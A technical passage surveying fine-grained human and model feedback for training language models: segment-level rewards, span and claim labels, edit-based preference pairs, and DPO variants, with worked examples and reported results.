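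The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which it learns from pairs of answers ranked using workers' corrections. The team matched each part of a worker's corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled. They then sampled four new answers to the same question, matched those in the same way, and treated the answer that missed less of the material as better. More than 90% of the 50 matches they checked were right.

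The policy trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, $L_k$ is the number of segments it scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

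Suppose the reward models judge the six-sentence canal answer correctly:

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 (each) | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 3, with the false date | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 5, on Cairo's museums | −0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

If the completeness model scores the answer at −0.5 for the missing length, the last token gets another −0.15. The answer's total is then 2.45, before the drift penalty.

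The sentence about Cairo lowers the reward more than the false date does because it contains two commas. The program splits "Cairo, the Egyptian capital, has several well-known museums" at the commas into three sub-sentences, and the relevance model penalises each one. Written without commas, as "The Egyptian capital Cairo has several well-known museums", it would be a single segment with a total of −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, and would raise the answer's reward despite being irrelevant. A team that adds up segment scores should do this arithmetic on a few real answers before training.

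PPO spreads each reward back over the preceding tokens, multiplying its weight by $\lambda$ for each token further back. In the question-answering experiments, the best $\lambda$ was 0.95 for segment rewards and 0.99 for a single reward at the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no other discounting, the first token of a 20-token sentence receives about 38% of the reward at the end of that sentence, while the first token of a 100-token answer receives only 0.6% of a reward at the end of the answer. Segment rewards therefore act mostly on the sentence they are given for, although PPO's value model, which predicts later rewards, also passes some credit back.

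### What the finer rewards improved

The cleanest test of where to place a reward involved no human span labels. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, using an existing toxicity scorer as the reward. One version received a single reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the complete output. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused:

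$$R(x,y,j) = \mathrm{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - \mathrm{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

If toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third, the second sentence gets a reward of −0.6 and the third gets +0.1. The sum of these rewards differs from the single reward only by a constant, so both versions contain the same information about the complete output, but the sentence-level version spreads it across the sentences instead of giving it all at the end.

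Sentence rewards reduced toxicity more than the single reward did. The toxicity of the worst of four outputs per prompt, averaged over prompts, was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Text quality also held up better with sentence rewards, where perplexity (a measure of how unlikely another language model finds the text) was 9.77, against 11.75 with the single reward. Outputs had at most 48 tokens, so the placement of the rewards made a difference even in very short texts. However, the same scorer produced both the rewards and the test results, and the team tuned the drift penalty separately for each version.

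For question answering, Wu and colleagues compared the span-trained policy with one trained on whole-response comparisons. The scores below come from the span-trained policy's own reward models, which favours it:

| Policy | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Whole-response comparisons | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
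| Span labels | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

Workers who checked answers to 200 test questions found the same pattern. They also judged the span-trained policy's answer more complete on 39 questions (19.5%) and less complete on 19 (9.5%), a split that chance alone would produce only about 1% of the time.

The overall verdict was much closer. Of the 200 questions, workers preferred the span-trained answer on 61 (30.5%), preferred the other on 49 (24.5%) and called 90 (45%) a tie. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would turn up nearly 30% of the time, and the 95% interval for the six-point lead runs from about −4 to +16 points. The result is therefore not good evidence that users would prefer the span-trained answers. It does suggest that span training did not badly damage overall quality, even though the policy never trained on an overall verdict.

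The reward models differed more clearly. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, and the model trained on overall preferences did so 57.2% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. The preference model had more than twice as many training pairs, 14,981 against 6,821. Wu and colleagues conclude that overall quality is more ambiguous than a single type of error. That is plausible, but the completeness pairs came from an automatic matching rule, which is easier to learn than the judgments of 15 people.

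The segment classifiers were only moderately accurate. The relevance model was right on 69.6% of sub-sentences and the factuality model on 77.8% of sentences. At the error rates in the training data, always answering "no error" would have been right 52% and 68% of the time, respectively. The 20 relevance-model mistakes that the researchers examined all concerned background information that one reader might find useful and another might not.

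### Did the span labels cost the same?

Wu and colleagues write that their span labels cost no more than comparisons. Each task took a worker about six minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average, or about $4,700 for the 2,853 training questions. In the span task, a worker read one answer, marked its errors, located the missing information and wrote a correction. In the comparison task, a worker read four answers and compared all six pairs, so the span labels cost four times as much per answer.

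Workers in both tasks also saw the reference answer, so that everyone would interpret the ambiguous questions as ASQA's writers had. Wu and colleagues expect that other projects could do without it. That may be optimistic, because the instructions count background information as relevant if the reference answer uses it. Without a reference, workers would need another way to decide whether a fact about Egypt belongs in an answer about the canal. They would probably take longer and agree less often, though the team did not test this.

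Span labels look better when compared with human-written answers, which took ASQA's writers about 15 minutes each. On 22% of questions, workers judged the span-trained policy's answer more complete than that of a model fine-tuned on all the human answers, and on 17% they judged it less complete. This difference is also small enough to be chance, but the span-trained policy was at least about as complete, and its labels took less time to collect.

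### Reward models that compete

A separate reward model for each error type lets a team adjust how much each type counts. Wu and colleagues tried relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 while keeping the other weights fixed. As the weight fell, average answer length rose from 75 to 99 to 110 words, and the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 82% to 86%. The longer answers included more material from the passages, which made them more accurate but less focused.

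The rewards also competed within a single training run. The relevance reward climbed for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then recovered. To see what each reward model was holding back, the team removed them one at a time:

| Reward models | No relevance error | No factual error | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 words |
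| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 words |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 words |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 words |

The policy trained without the relevance model copied long stretches of the passages, and the completeness score nearly tripled. Asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012, this policy recounted the salvage operation and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. The policy trained without the factuality model answered in one sentence that raising the ship had cost about 2 billion dollars, but the passage gives that figure for the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

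Training can therefore make an error type much worse if the protocol leaves it out, because the remaining rewards may favour it. Before collecting labels, a team should ask how the policy could avoid each error type it plans to label, and whether another label would catch that behaviour.

### Sentence and claim labels from models

Language models can now mark spans far more cheaply than people. Kasner and colleagues had models and crowdworkers mark errors in texts, such as weather forecasts, that were generated from data. Crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60. When the researchers checked samples without knowing the source of the model marks, they judged 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the workers' marks fully correct. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones are probably better. The workers' result is more worrying because they had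 passed a qualification test.

The two groups also found different errors. Even the model marks that the researchers accepted had only a 24% character overlap with the workers' marks of the same category. A single pass by either group will miss many errors, so the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a sentence is sound.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, brought sentence labels into direct preference optimization. They sampled several answers to each question and had ANAH-v2, a model built for the task, label each sentence as factual or not. The answer with the highest share of factual sentences became the preferred response and the one with the lowest share the rejected response. Ordinary DPO treats all sentences in an answer alike, so Mask-DPO leaves the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true ones in the rejected answer out of the loss:

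$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i\in C_w}\log\rho_\theta(s_i) \;-\; \beta\sum_{j\in E_l}\log\rho_\theta(s_j)\Big)$$

Here $C_w$ is the set of correct sentences in the preferred answer, $E_l$ is the set of false sentences in the rejected one, and $\rho_\theta(s)$ is the probability ratio from the DPO loss, computed for one sentence given the text before it. If the six-sentence canal answer is the rejected one, training lowers the probability of only the sentence with the false date. It doesn't penalize the true sentence about de Lesseps, but it doesn't penalize the one about Cairo either, because the labels cover only truth.

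Gu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ANAH-v2 and with FactScore, which breaks an answer into single facts and checks each one:

| Evaluator | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2 | 49.2% | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| FactScore | 19.4% | 23.4% | 25.6% |

The mask adds nine points when scored by the model that made the training labels and two when scored by the independent evaluator, so two is the safer estimate. On biographies, which were absent from the training data, the share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, so the policy became more accurate partly by making fewer claims.

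Others use the single claim as the unit. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, extract every verifiable claim from an answer and check it against web search results. Their reward combines three terms:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer beats the base model's}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number. The first term measures precision and the second detail, and for the third a language model compares the answer with one from the base model. This $\lambda$ is only a weight, unrelated to the one in PPO. On six sets of factual questions, the terms competed much as Wu and colleagues' reward models had:

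| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The canal answer shows why precision is not enough on its own. If each sentence counts as one claim, the answer has five supported claims out of six. Its precision term, which divides supported claims by total claims plus one, is therefore 5/7, or 0.71. Correcting the date raises the term to 6/7, or 0.86, but leaving the date wrong and adding ten true statements about Cairo raises it to 15/17, or 0.88. In an early experiment, a policy that had little information about the lawyer Leon Wildes acknowledged this and then listed facts about immigration law.

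When labels on individual claims are averaged into one reward for the whole answer, the reward doesn't identify which claim was false. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward of this kind, the share of supported claims, with a binary reward that gave a whole answer 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. The binary reward cut the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the claim-based reward cut it to 40.6%. The two differed more in general quality. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the claim-based one. The experiment is good evidence against averaging claim labels into one score, but not against finer units in general, because it didn't test rewards placed on the claims themselves.

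In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five factuality methods and compared them on one 8-billion-parameter model. One of them, FactAlign, adds a sentence-level term to its loss. Its published checkpoint improved on its base model by 2.7 points. The researchers' own training run, which lacked the general-purpose data in the original mix, ended 2.6 points below its baseline, whereas the published gain was 24.8 points. FactAlign's developers had also seen no gain without that data, so the sentence labels alone can't explain the improvement. In the shared comparison, none of the methods gave a substantial gain over the same model without factuality training. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with smaller budgets than the originals, and did not test Mask-DPO, so their results are a reason for caution about sentence labels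 but don't settle whether they help.

They also audited the claim labels. Two of the researchers judged 300 claims and agreed on 78%, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on such labels would often penalize a policy for true statements, usually because the search had found no evidence for them. *FARCA* (2026) addresses this by scoring each claim from −1 for contradicted to +1 for supported, with 0 for neutral, and by giving less weight to checks that look unreliable. Claims are also less stable units than sentences. When Amatya and colleagues ran the extraction twice on the same answers, fewer than half yielded identical lists of claims.

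Span labels can also train the checker instead of the policy. In *HARPO* (2026), adding span labels to whole-response labels raised a hallucination detector's F1 for locating spans from 44.4 to 50.4. Its F1 for flagging whole responses rose only from 77.4 to 78.1, so the spans add little if a team needs only a yes-or-no verdict. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) replaced a span-level reward with a binary one because its models struggled to write false claims and mark them correctly at the same time. *Features as Rewards* (2026), by contrast, has Gemini 2.5 Pro mark factual spans and check them with web search. It then trains small classifiers to predict those labels from the internal activations of a frozen copy of the starting model, which avoids a new search for every reward.

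### Writing a span protocol

The team should choose the training segments before labelling starts and run the splitter on real answers, because commas, lists and headings can all produce odd pieces. Annotators can still highlight freely. A workable rule is to highlight the shortest stretch that contains one mistake, and storing the exact positions lets the team try other segments later. The team should measure agreement on the segments, because ordinary kappa needs a fixed set of items, which free spans don't provide. Written rules for borderline cases, such as rounded numbers, are worth the effort even when the annotator is a model. In Kasner and colleagues' tests, removing the detailed guidelines lowered one model's overlap score with expert labels from 0.20 to 0.11.

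A phrase can be both irrelevant and false. Letting annotators apply both labels takes more time but records both errors. If each span gets only one label, the instructions need a fixed order of priority, and the training code must treat the unassessed error type as unknown. Wu and colleagues did this by leaving sentences labeled only with a relevance error out of the factuality model's loss. Counting those sentences as factually correct would have taught the model that some false sentences were true. Keeping "false" and "unverifiable" as separate labels also helps, even if training merges them at first, because a claim may seem unverifiable only because the annotator searched poorly.

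Omissions should have their own field, where the worker points to the source sentence or writes the missing fact. Adding a "missing" category to the span tool isn't enough. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people and models both had low agreement on that category. The field should also record how serious the omission is. In QA-Feedback, only 31% of the passage sentences that workers listed as missing contained an answer to the question, and 27% contained minor background. A rule that counts every such gap would label most answers incomplete and push the policy towards longer answers.

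Wu and colleagues found that relevance spans of fewer than five words usually carried little information or came from overly strict workers, so they dropped those spans before training. They did not apply this filter to factual errors, where a one-word mark such as "1896" may be the most important one in the answer. A severity rating for each span would let a team discard trivial marks without relying on their length.

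## Collecting edits and turning them into preference pairs

The workers who built QA-Feedback corrected every answer, but the researchers used those corrections only to rank answers by completeness. A team can also train directly on each correction as an edit pair.

In DPO, such a pair has much of the effect of a span label. Suppose an editor changes only "1896" to "1869" in the canal answer. The two texts are identical up to the date, so their log-probabilities there cancel exactly in the loss. The true sentence about de Lesseps comes after the date, and its context differs by only one number between the two texts, so its terms nearly cancel and most of the training signal falls on the date.

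In practice, people find the faults and rewrite the text themselves, people mark the faults for a model to fix, or a model does both steps.

### People who rewrite the text

For years, post-editors at translation companies have corrected machine translations before publication, and the companies have usually discarded the original output. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, kept both versions and trained on them as preference pairs. Post-editors change a translation to improve it, so the edited version can be treated as the preferred one. This avoids asking an annotator to choose between two plausible translations, which may require weighing fluency against faithfulness.

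However, post-editors leave many translations unchanged. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, they left 6% of 7,000 German translations untouched, but 57% of 9,290 Russian ones. The Russian set therefore yields only about 4,000 pairs.

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected image descriptions by rewriting only the parts that didn't match the picture, an average of 2.65 segments in answers of about 64 words. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. Pairing an answer with its correction removes most of the differences in wording and superficial habits, such as length, that two independently written answers would have. A model trained on 200 corrected answers hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many whole-response comparisons. Those comparisons came from another project with its own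 answers and annotators, so the format of the labels may explain only part of the difference in the amount of data needed.

More recently, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) applied the idea to prose. Its LAMP dataset contains 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then edited, with more than 8,000 separate edits in total. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The study found no significant difference in the kinds of edits that GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 needed.

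Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 of these paragraphs and tested them on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five datasets. A small model averaged 67.7% accuracy when trained only on the pairs, 73.4% when trained only on the scores, and 74.3% when trained on both. It is therefore worth asking editors for a score before and after they edit.

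But the best model's accuracy varied widely between datasets. It was right on 99.8% of the pairs in a dataset that compares human writing with AI writing, where a commercial AI-text detector scored 100%. On crowd judgments of two AI answers, it was right 51.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A human edited every preferred text in LAMP, while every rejected text is raw model output, so a reward model can learn to recognise traces of human writing instead of quality. The best model did learn more than that, since it scored 72.6% on held-out LAMP pairs and the detector scored only 56.5%.

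### People who mark faults for a model to fix

Rewriting takes more effort than highlighting. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues asked people only to highlight the parts of an answer they liked and disliked and say why. The model that wrote the answer then fixed the disliked parts.

The questions were deliberately demanding and were about Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given the source document in its prompt, wrote two answers to each question. In a pilot, three annotators explained their highlights in their own words, and the researchers turned the explanations into a checklist of reasons. Four new annotators then highlighted spans in both answers, ticked the reasons that applied and chose the better answer.

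The 277 annotated answers contain 1,303 disliked spans, or 4.7 per answer, but only 145 liked ones. Based on the published word counts, the average highlight is about 79 words long, closer to a short paragraph than to a phrase.

To rewrite an answer, Llama received the answer, one annotator's feedback and the source document. It had to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and output the whole answer after each change. It could alter nearby words to keep the text coherent. A program rejected any chain of rewrites in which a single step changed several places, and Llama tried again. This produced 277 chains with 1,303 rewriting steps.

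Suppose an annotator dislikes the date and the Cairo sentence in the canal answer. The chain then has three versions:

- $a^0$, the original
- $a^1$, with the date corrected
- $a^2$, with the Cairo sentence removed as well

The stepwise pairs are $a^0$ against $a^1$ and $a^1$ against $a^2$. The full-rewrite pair is $a^0$ against $a^2$.

Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers with the full protocol and 419 seconds with a plain comparison, so highlighting and giving reasons added about 9% to the time. They probably spent most of the time reading, because both tasks require a careful look at a hard question and two long answers. The study didn't measure how long it takes to mark up a single answer without comparing it to another.

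All four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, since the instructions didn't ask for every fault and an annotator might well accept marks that others made. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by showing annotators each other's marks. They also didn't measure agreement on fixed sentences, which had worked well for QA-Feedback.

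### What the rewrites were worth

CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on each kind of pair. Four people then judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new questions, and an automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions. The results are Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The intervals are for the gap between each model and the best one, as judged by people.

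| Training data | Pairs | Elo, people | 95% interval for the gap | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, supervised training only | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Whole-response comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit in each chain | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
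| Stepwise edits, random sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

Stepwise edits lead comparisons by 169 points, which corresponds to winning 73% of the time, but the interval runs from 51% to 81%. The lead was larger and more certain with the automatic judge. Stepwise edits lead full rewrites by 22 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of the time and is not statistically significant.

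The comparison with whole-response labels isn't quite fair. Before preference training, every model that learned from edits had supervised training to reproduce the final rewrites. The model that learned from comparisons skipped this stage because it had no rewrites. The stage didn't improve Elo by itself, but it may have made the later training more effective. The test would have been fairer if the comparison model had first had supervised training on the preferred answers.

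The number of pairs is a poor measure of this data's value. One annotated pair of answers yields about 10.4 training pairs instead of one, which makes the protocol more than nine times as fast per pair, but CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs. Their results support the warning, because cutting the stepwise pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the score by only 14 Elo points. The choice of edits seems to matter more. The same number of first edits, which fix only the leftmost fault in each answer, scored 95 points lower with people and 167 lower with the automatic judge.

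They also describe the rise from 1612 to 1634 as the benefit of 9% more annotation time. But full rewrites and stepwise edits use the same annotations, so the extra time should be compared with the rise from 1465.

### Revisions by a model alone

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, introduced CLAIR, a method in which a stronger model, rather than a person, improves the training model's answers with small changes. They used GPT-4-turbo to revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts, and built three other datasets from the same prompts. The table gives the average token overlap between the two responses and the gain on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

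| Preferred and rejected responses | Overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Better over worse of two Llama answers | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Better over worse of two answers by other models | 18% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answer over Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

APO-zero is a loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed as an alternative to DPO. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response in both the first and last rows, so the difference between them is good evidence that starting from the original answer helps. Revisions also beat fresh answers with both losses on a later version of the test.

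The lead over ordinary comparisons is less secure. Each model's figure comes from the best of its 18 checkpoints, and the lead with APO-zero shrank from 3 points to 0.6 on the later version of the test. On AlpacaEval, the best model trained on comparisons improved more than the best one trained on revisions. With plain DPO, the revisions barely helped on the original test.

GPT-4-turbo's revisions weren't very small. They shared only slightly more tokens with Llama's original answers than two separate Llama answers shared with each other. In one example, Llama miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table. GPT-4-turbo corrected the count but also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". In the resulting preference pair, both changes count as improvements.

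### Why near-identical pairs can break DPO

The DPO loss depends only on how far the preferred response has gained on the rejected one. Both can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose training changes only the probabilities of the date in the canal answer, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 (preferred) | 30% | 75% | 15% |
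| 1896 (rejected) | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Any other date | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In outcome A, the preferred date becomes 2.5 times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. In outcome B, the preferred date becomes half as likely and the rejected one a fiftieth as likely. The ratio of the preferred date's probability to the rejected one's rises by a factor of 25 in both outcomes, so the loss is the same. But in outcome B the model gives a wrong date 85% of the time, up from 70% before training.

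This fall in the preferred response's probability is called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) showed that the lost probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning, so that training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it less safe. The failures arise when the model's internal representations of the two responses are similar, which makes it hard to lower the probability of one without also lowering the other's. Edit pairs are similar by design, and when CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on their stepwise edits, training sometimes degenerated catastrophically.

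Berger and colleagues observed the same coupling in milder form. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

On the German data, IPO lowered the probability of both the machine translation and the post-edit. Supervised training on post-edits alone raised both, even though the training data did not include the faulty machine translations.

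A fixed gap is also harder to reach when few tokens differ. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the ratio of the preferred text's probability to the rejected text's must grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If the texts differ at 50 positions, each needs to contribute a factor of only about 1.1, but if they differ in a single date, that token has to contribute the full factor of 148.

### Changing the loss or the order of training

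One remedy is a loss that controls the direction of each response. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ of the preferred and rejected responses, so that a positive value means the response has become more likely since training began. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed two versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

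APO-zero favours raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one. APO-down favours lowering both, with the rejected one falling further. Two outcomes with the same gap show the difference:

| $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −3 | 0.002 | −0.91 | −0.04 |
| −1 | −7 | 0.002 | −0.27 | −0.73 |

DPO treats the outcomes as equal and almost finished. APO-zero has a much lower loss on the first, and APO-down on the second.

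D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred responses are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down when they are worse. Their results fit this rule. On the CLAIR revisions, APO-zero gained 7.65 points, while APO-down lost 1.05 even at its best checkpoint. But CH-Wang and colleagues chose their loss by validation performance, and APO-down did best for every kind of edit pair, even though the rewrites were meant to improve on the model's own answers. A team should therefore try several losses instead of relying on the rule.

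Another remedy is supervised training on the edited texts before preference training. Berger and colleagues tested it with Tower-Base, a multilingual model that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. The quality scores come from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic metric. The first column shows how often the model gave the German post-edit a higher average log-probability per token than the machine translation.

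| Training | Favours the post-edit | German quality | Russian quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Supervised | 61.7% | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 68.3% | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised, then IPO | 69.9% | 97.5 | 94.4 |

The Russian column shows why supervised training comes before IPO. Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the source text. IPO can rerank two translations, but if the model is unlikely to write either, both may stay unlikely. Supervised training makes good translations likely, and IPO then separates them from the faulty ones. Adding IPO produces small but statistically significant gains in both languages.

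A team can also give the changed tokens more weight. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual log-probability in DPO with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ is the set of corrected tokens, and $N = |U| + \gamma|C|$. They set $\gamma$ to 5, so four corrected tokens in an 80-token answer carry 21% of the weight instead of 5%.

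The measured benefit of the extra weighting is slight. On a human-checked test of 146 answers, the original model hallucinated in 74.7% of them. Fine-tuning on an existing set of questions about images reduced this to 65.1%, plain DPO on the corrections to 57.5%, and DPO with the extra weighting to 55.5%, which is three fewer answers than plain DPO. Weighting also doesn't control whether the probabilities of the corrected and original answers rise or fall, because the DPO loss still depends only on the gap between them.

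*Unintentional Unalignment* instead proposes scoring each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, then removing the most similar pairs. This prevented the decline in safety in its experiments. But in a dataset of edits, the filter could remove the smallest and most precise corrections, so changing the loss function looks like the better first step.

### Edits stay close to the text they started from

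Editors usually repair a text instead of rewriting it, so the edited version keeps much of the original's wording and structure. This becomes a problem when the original came from an older, weaker model. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at Amazon, which had many post-edits of an old translation system's output and wanted to improve a newer model, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

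They measured the distance from each post-edit to both systems' translations with translation edit rate, roughly the number of word changes needed divided by the length of the text. Across 24,220 English-to-Hindi segments, the mean was 0.426 to the old system's output and 0.517 to the newer model's. The post-edit was closer to the old system in 55.3% of segments and closer to the new model in 23.7%, with the rest tied. Some of this gap could reflect a style that translators share with the old system, and there were no translations written from scratch to test that. Still, the gap is what we would expect if editors kept most of what they were given.

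Such a post-edit may be worse than the new model's own translation in most respects and still correct a fault that the new model shares, such as overly formal vocabulary. Training the model to imitate it then teaches the old system's habits along with the correction. Dhaipule and colleagues instead lower the probability of both the old translation and its post-edit, as in APO-down, and add a term that protects the new model's own translation $y_b$:

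$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \max\Big(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\Big)$$

The penalty is zero unless $y_b$ becomes less likely than before training. If its probability halves, the penalty is 0.69. Another term limits how far the policy's predictions can drift at each token.

They measured the change in the share of Hindi translations that passed all seven quality checks by a language model, in percentage points:

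| Method | Passing all checks | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| New model, no training | – | 37.4 |
| Supervised training on post-edits | +1.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 | 39.1 |
| APO-down | +0.6 | 38.9 |
| APO-down with anchor | +7.4 | 41.0 |
| APO-down with anchor and token limit (StalePO) | +14.9 | 36.4 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. Style and fluency improved, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the model's ratings and 3.5 in the translators'. The gain was 4.6 points for Turkish, where the researchers hadn't filtered the post-edits for style. Dhaipule and colleagues write that the method needs all three parts together, but the anchor and APO-down give half the Hindi gain without the third. They also trained each method only once.

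BLEU measures word overlap with reference translations, which here were post-edits. Supervised training scored highest on BLEU and StalePO lowest, although StalePO improved the pass rate on the quality checks far more. One reason is that the style guide required everyday English loanwords in Hindi script, such as "enter", where the post-edits used formal Hindi words. A team that trains on edits of old outputs shouldn't also use edits of those outputs as its test.

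### Is an edit always an improvement?

Turning an edit into a preference pair means assuming that the revision is better, even though nobody has compared the two versions. In *LocQE*, Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) checked this assumption on English-to-German work at the translation company LILT. Across 317 source segments, German-speaking language-technology specialists scored machine translations, a model's revisions of them and the final human post-edits.

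| Comparison | First better | Second better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human post-edit, machine translation | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Model's edit, machine translation | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Human post-edit, model's edit | 52% | 23% | 25% |

Excluding ties, judges rated the human edit better 81% of the time and the model's edit better 62% of the time. Label noise doesn't explain all of the remainder, because clients have their own style rules and an outside judge may not recognise a change that follows them. The judges also weren't professional translators. But a dataset of unchecked model edits could have the preference backwards in about a quarter of its pairs.

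Small edits are the hardest to verify. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the writers' edits one at a time, each one raised the reward model's median score by 0.2. The model had learned to detect partial improvement even though they had trained it only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. In a separate test, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, compared with 80% when the gap was more than three points. Many single edits may therefore be too small for another reader to confirm as improvements. CH-Wang and colleagues also point out that an intermediate version could be worse than the original if only half of it has a new style or purpose.

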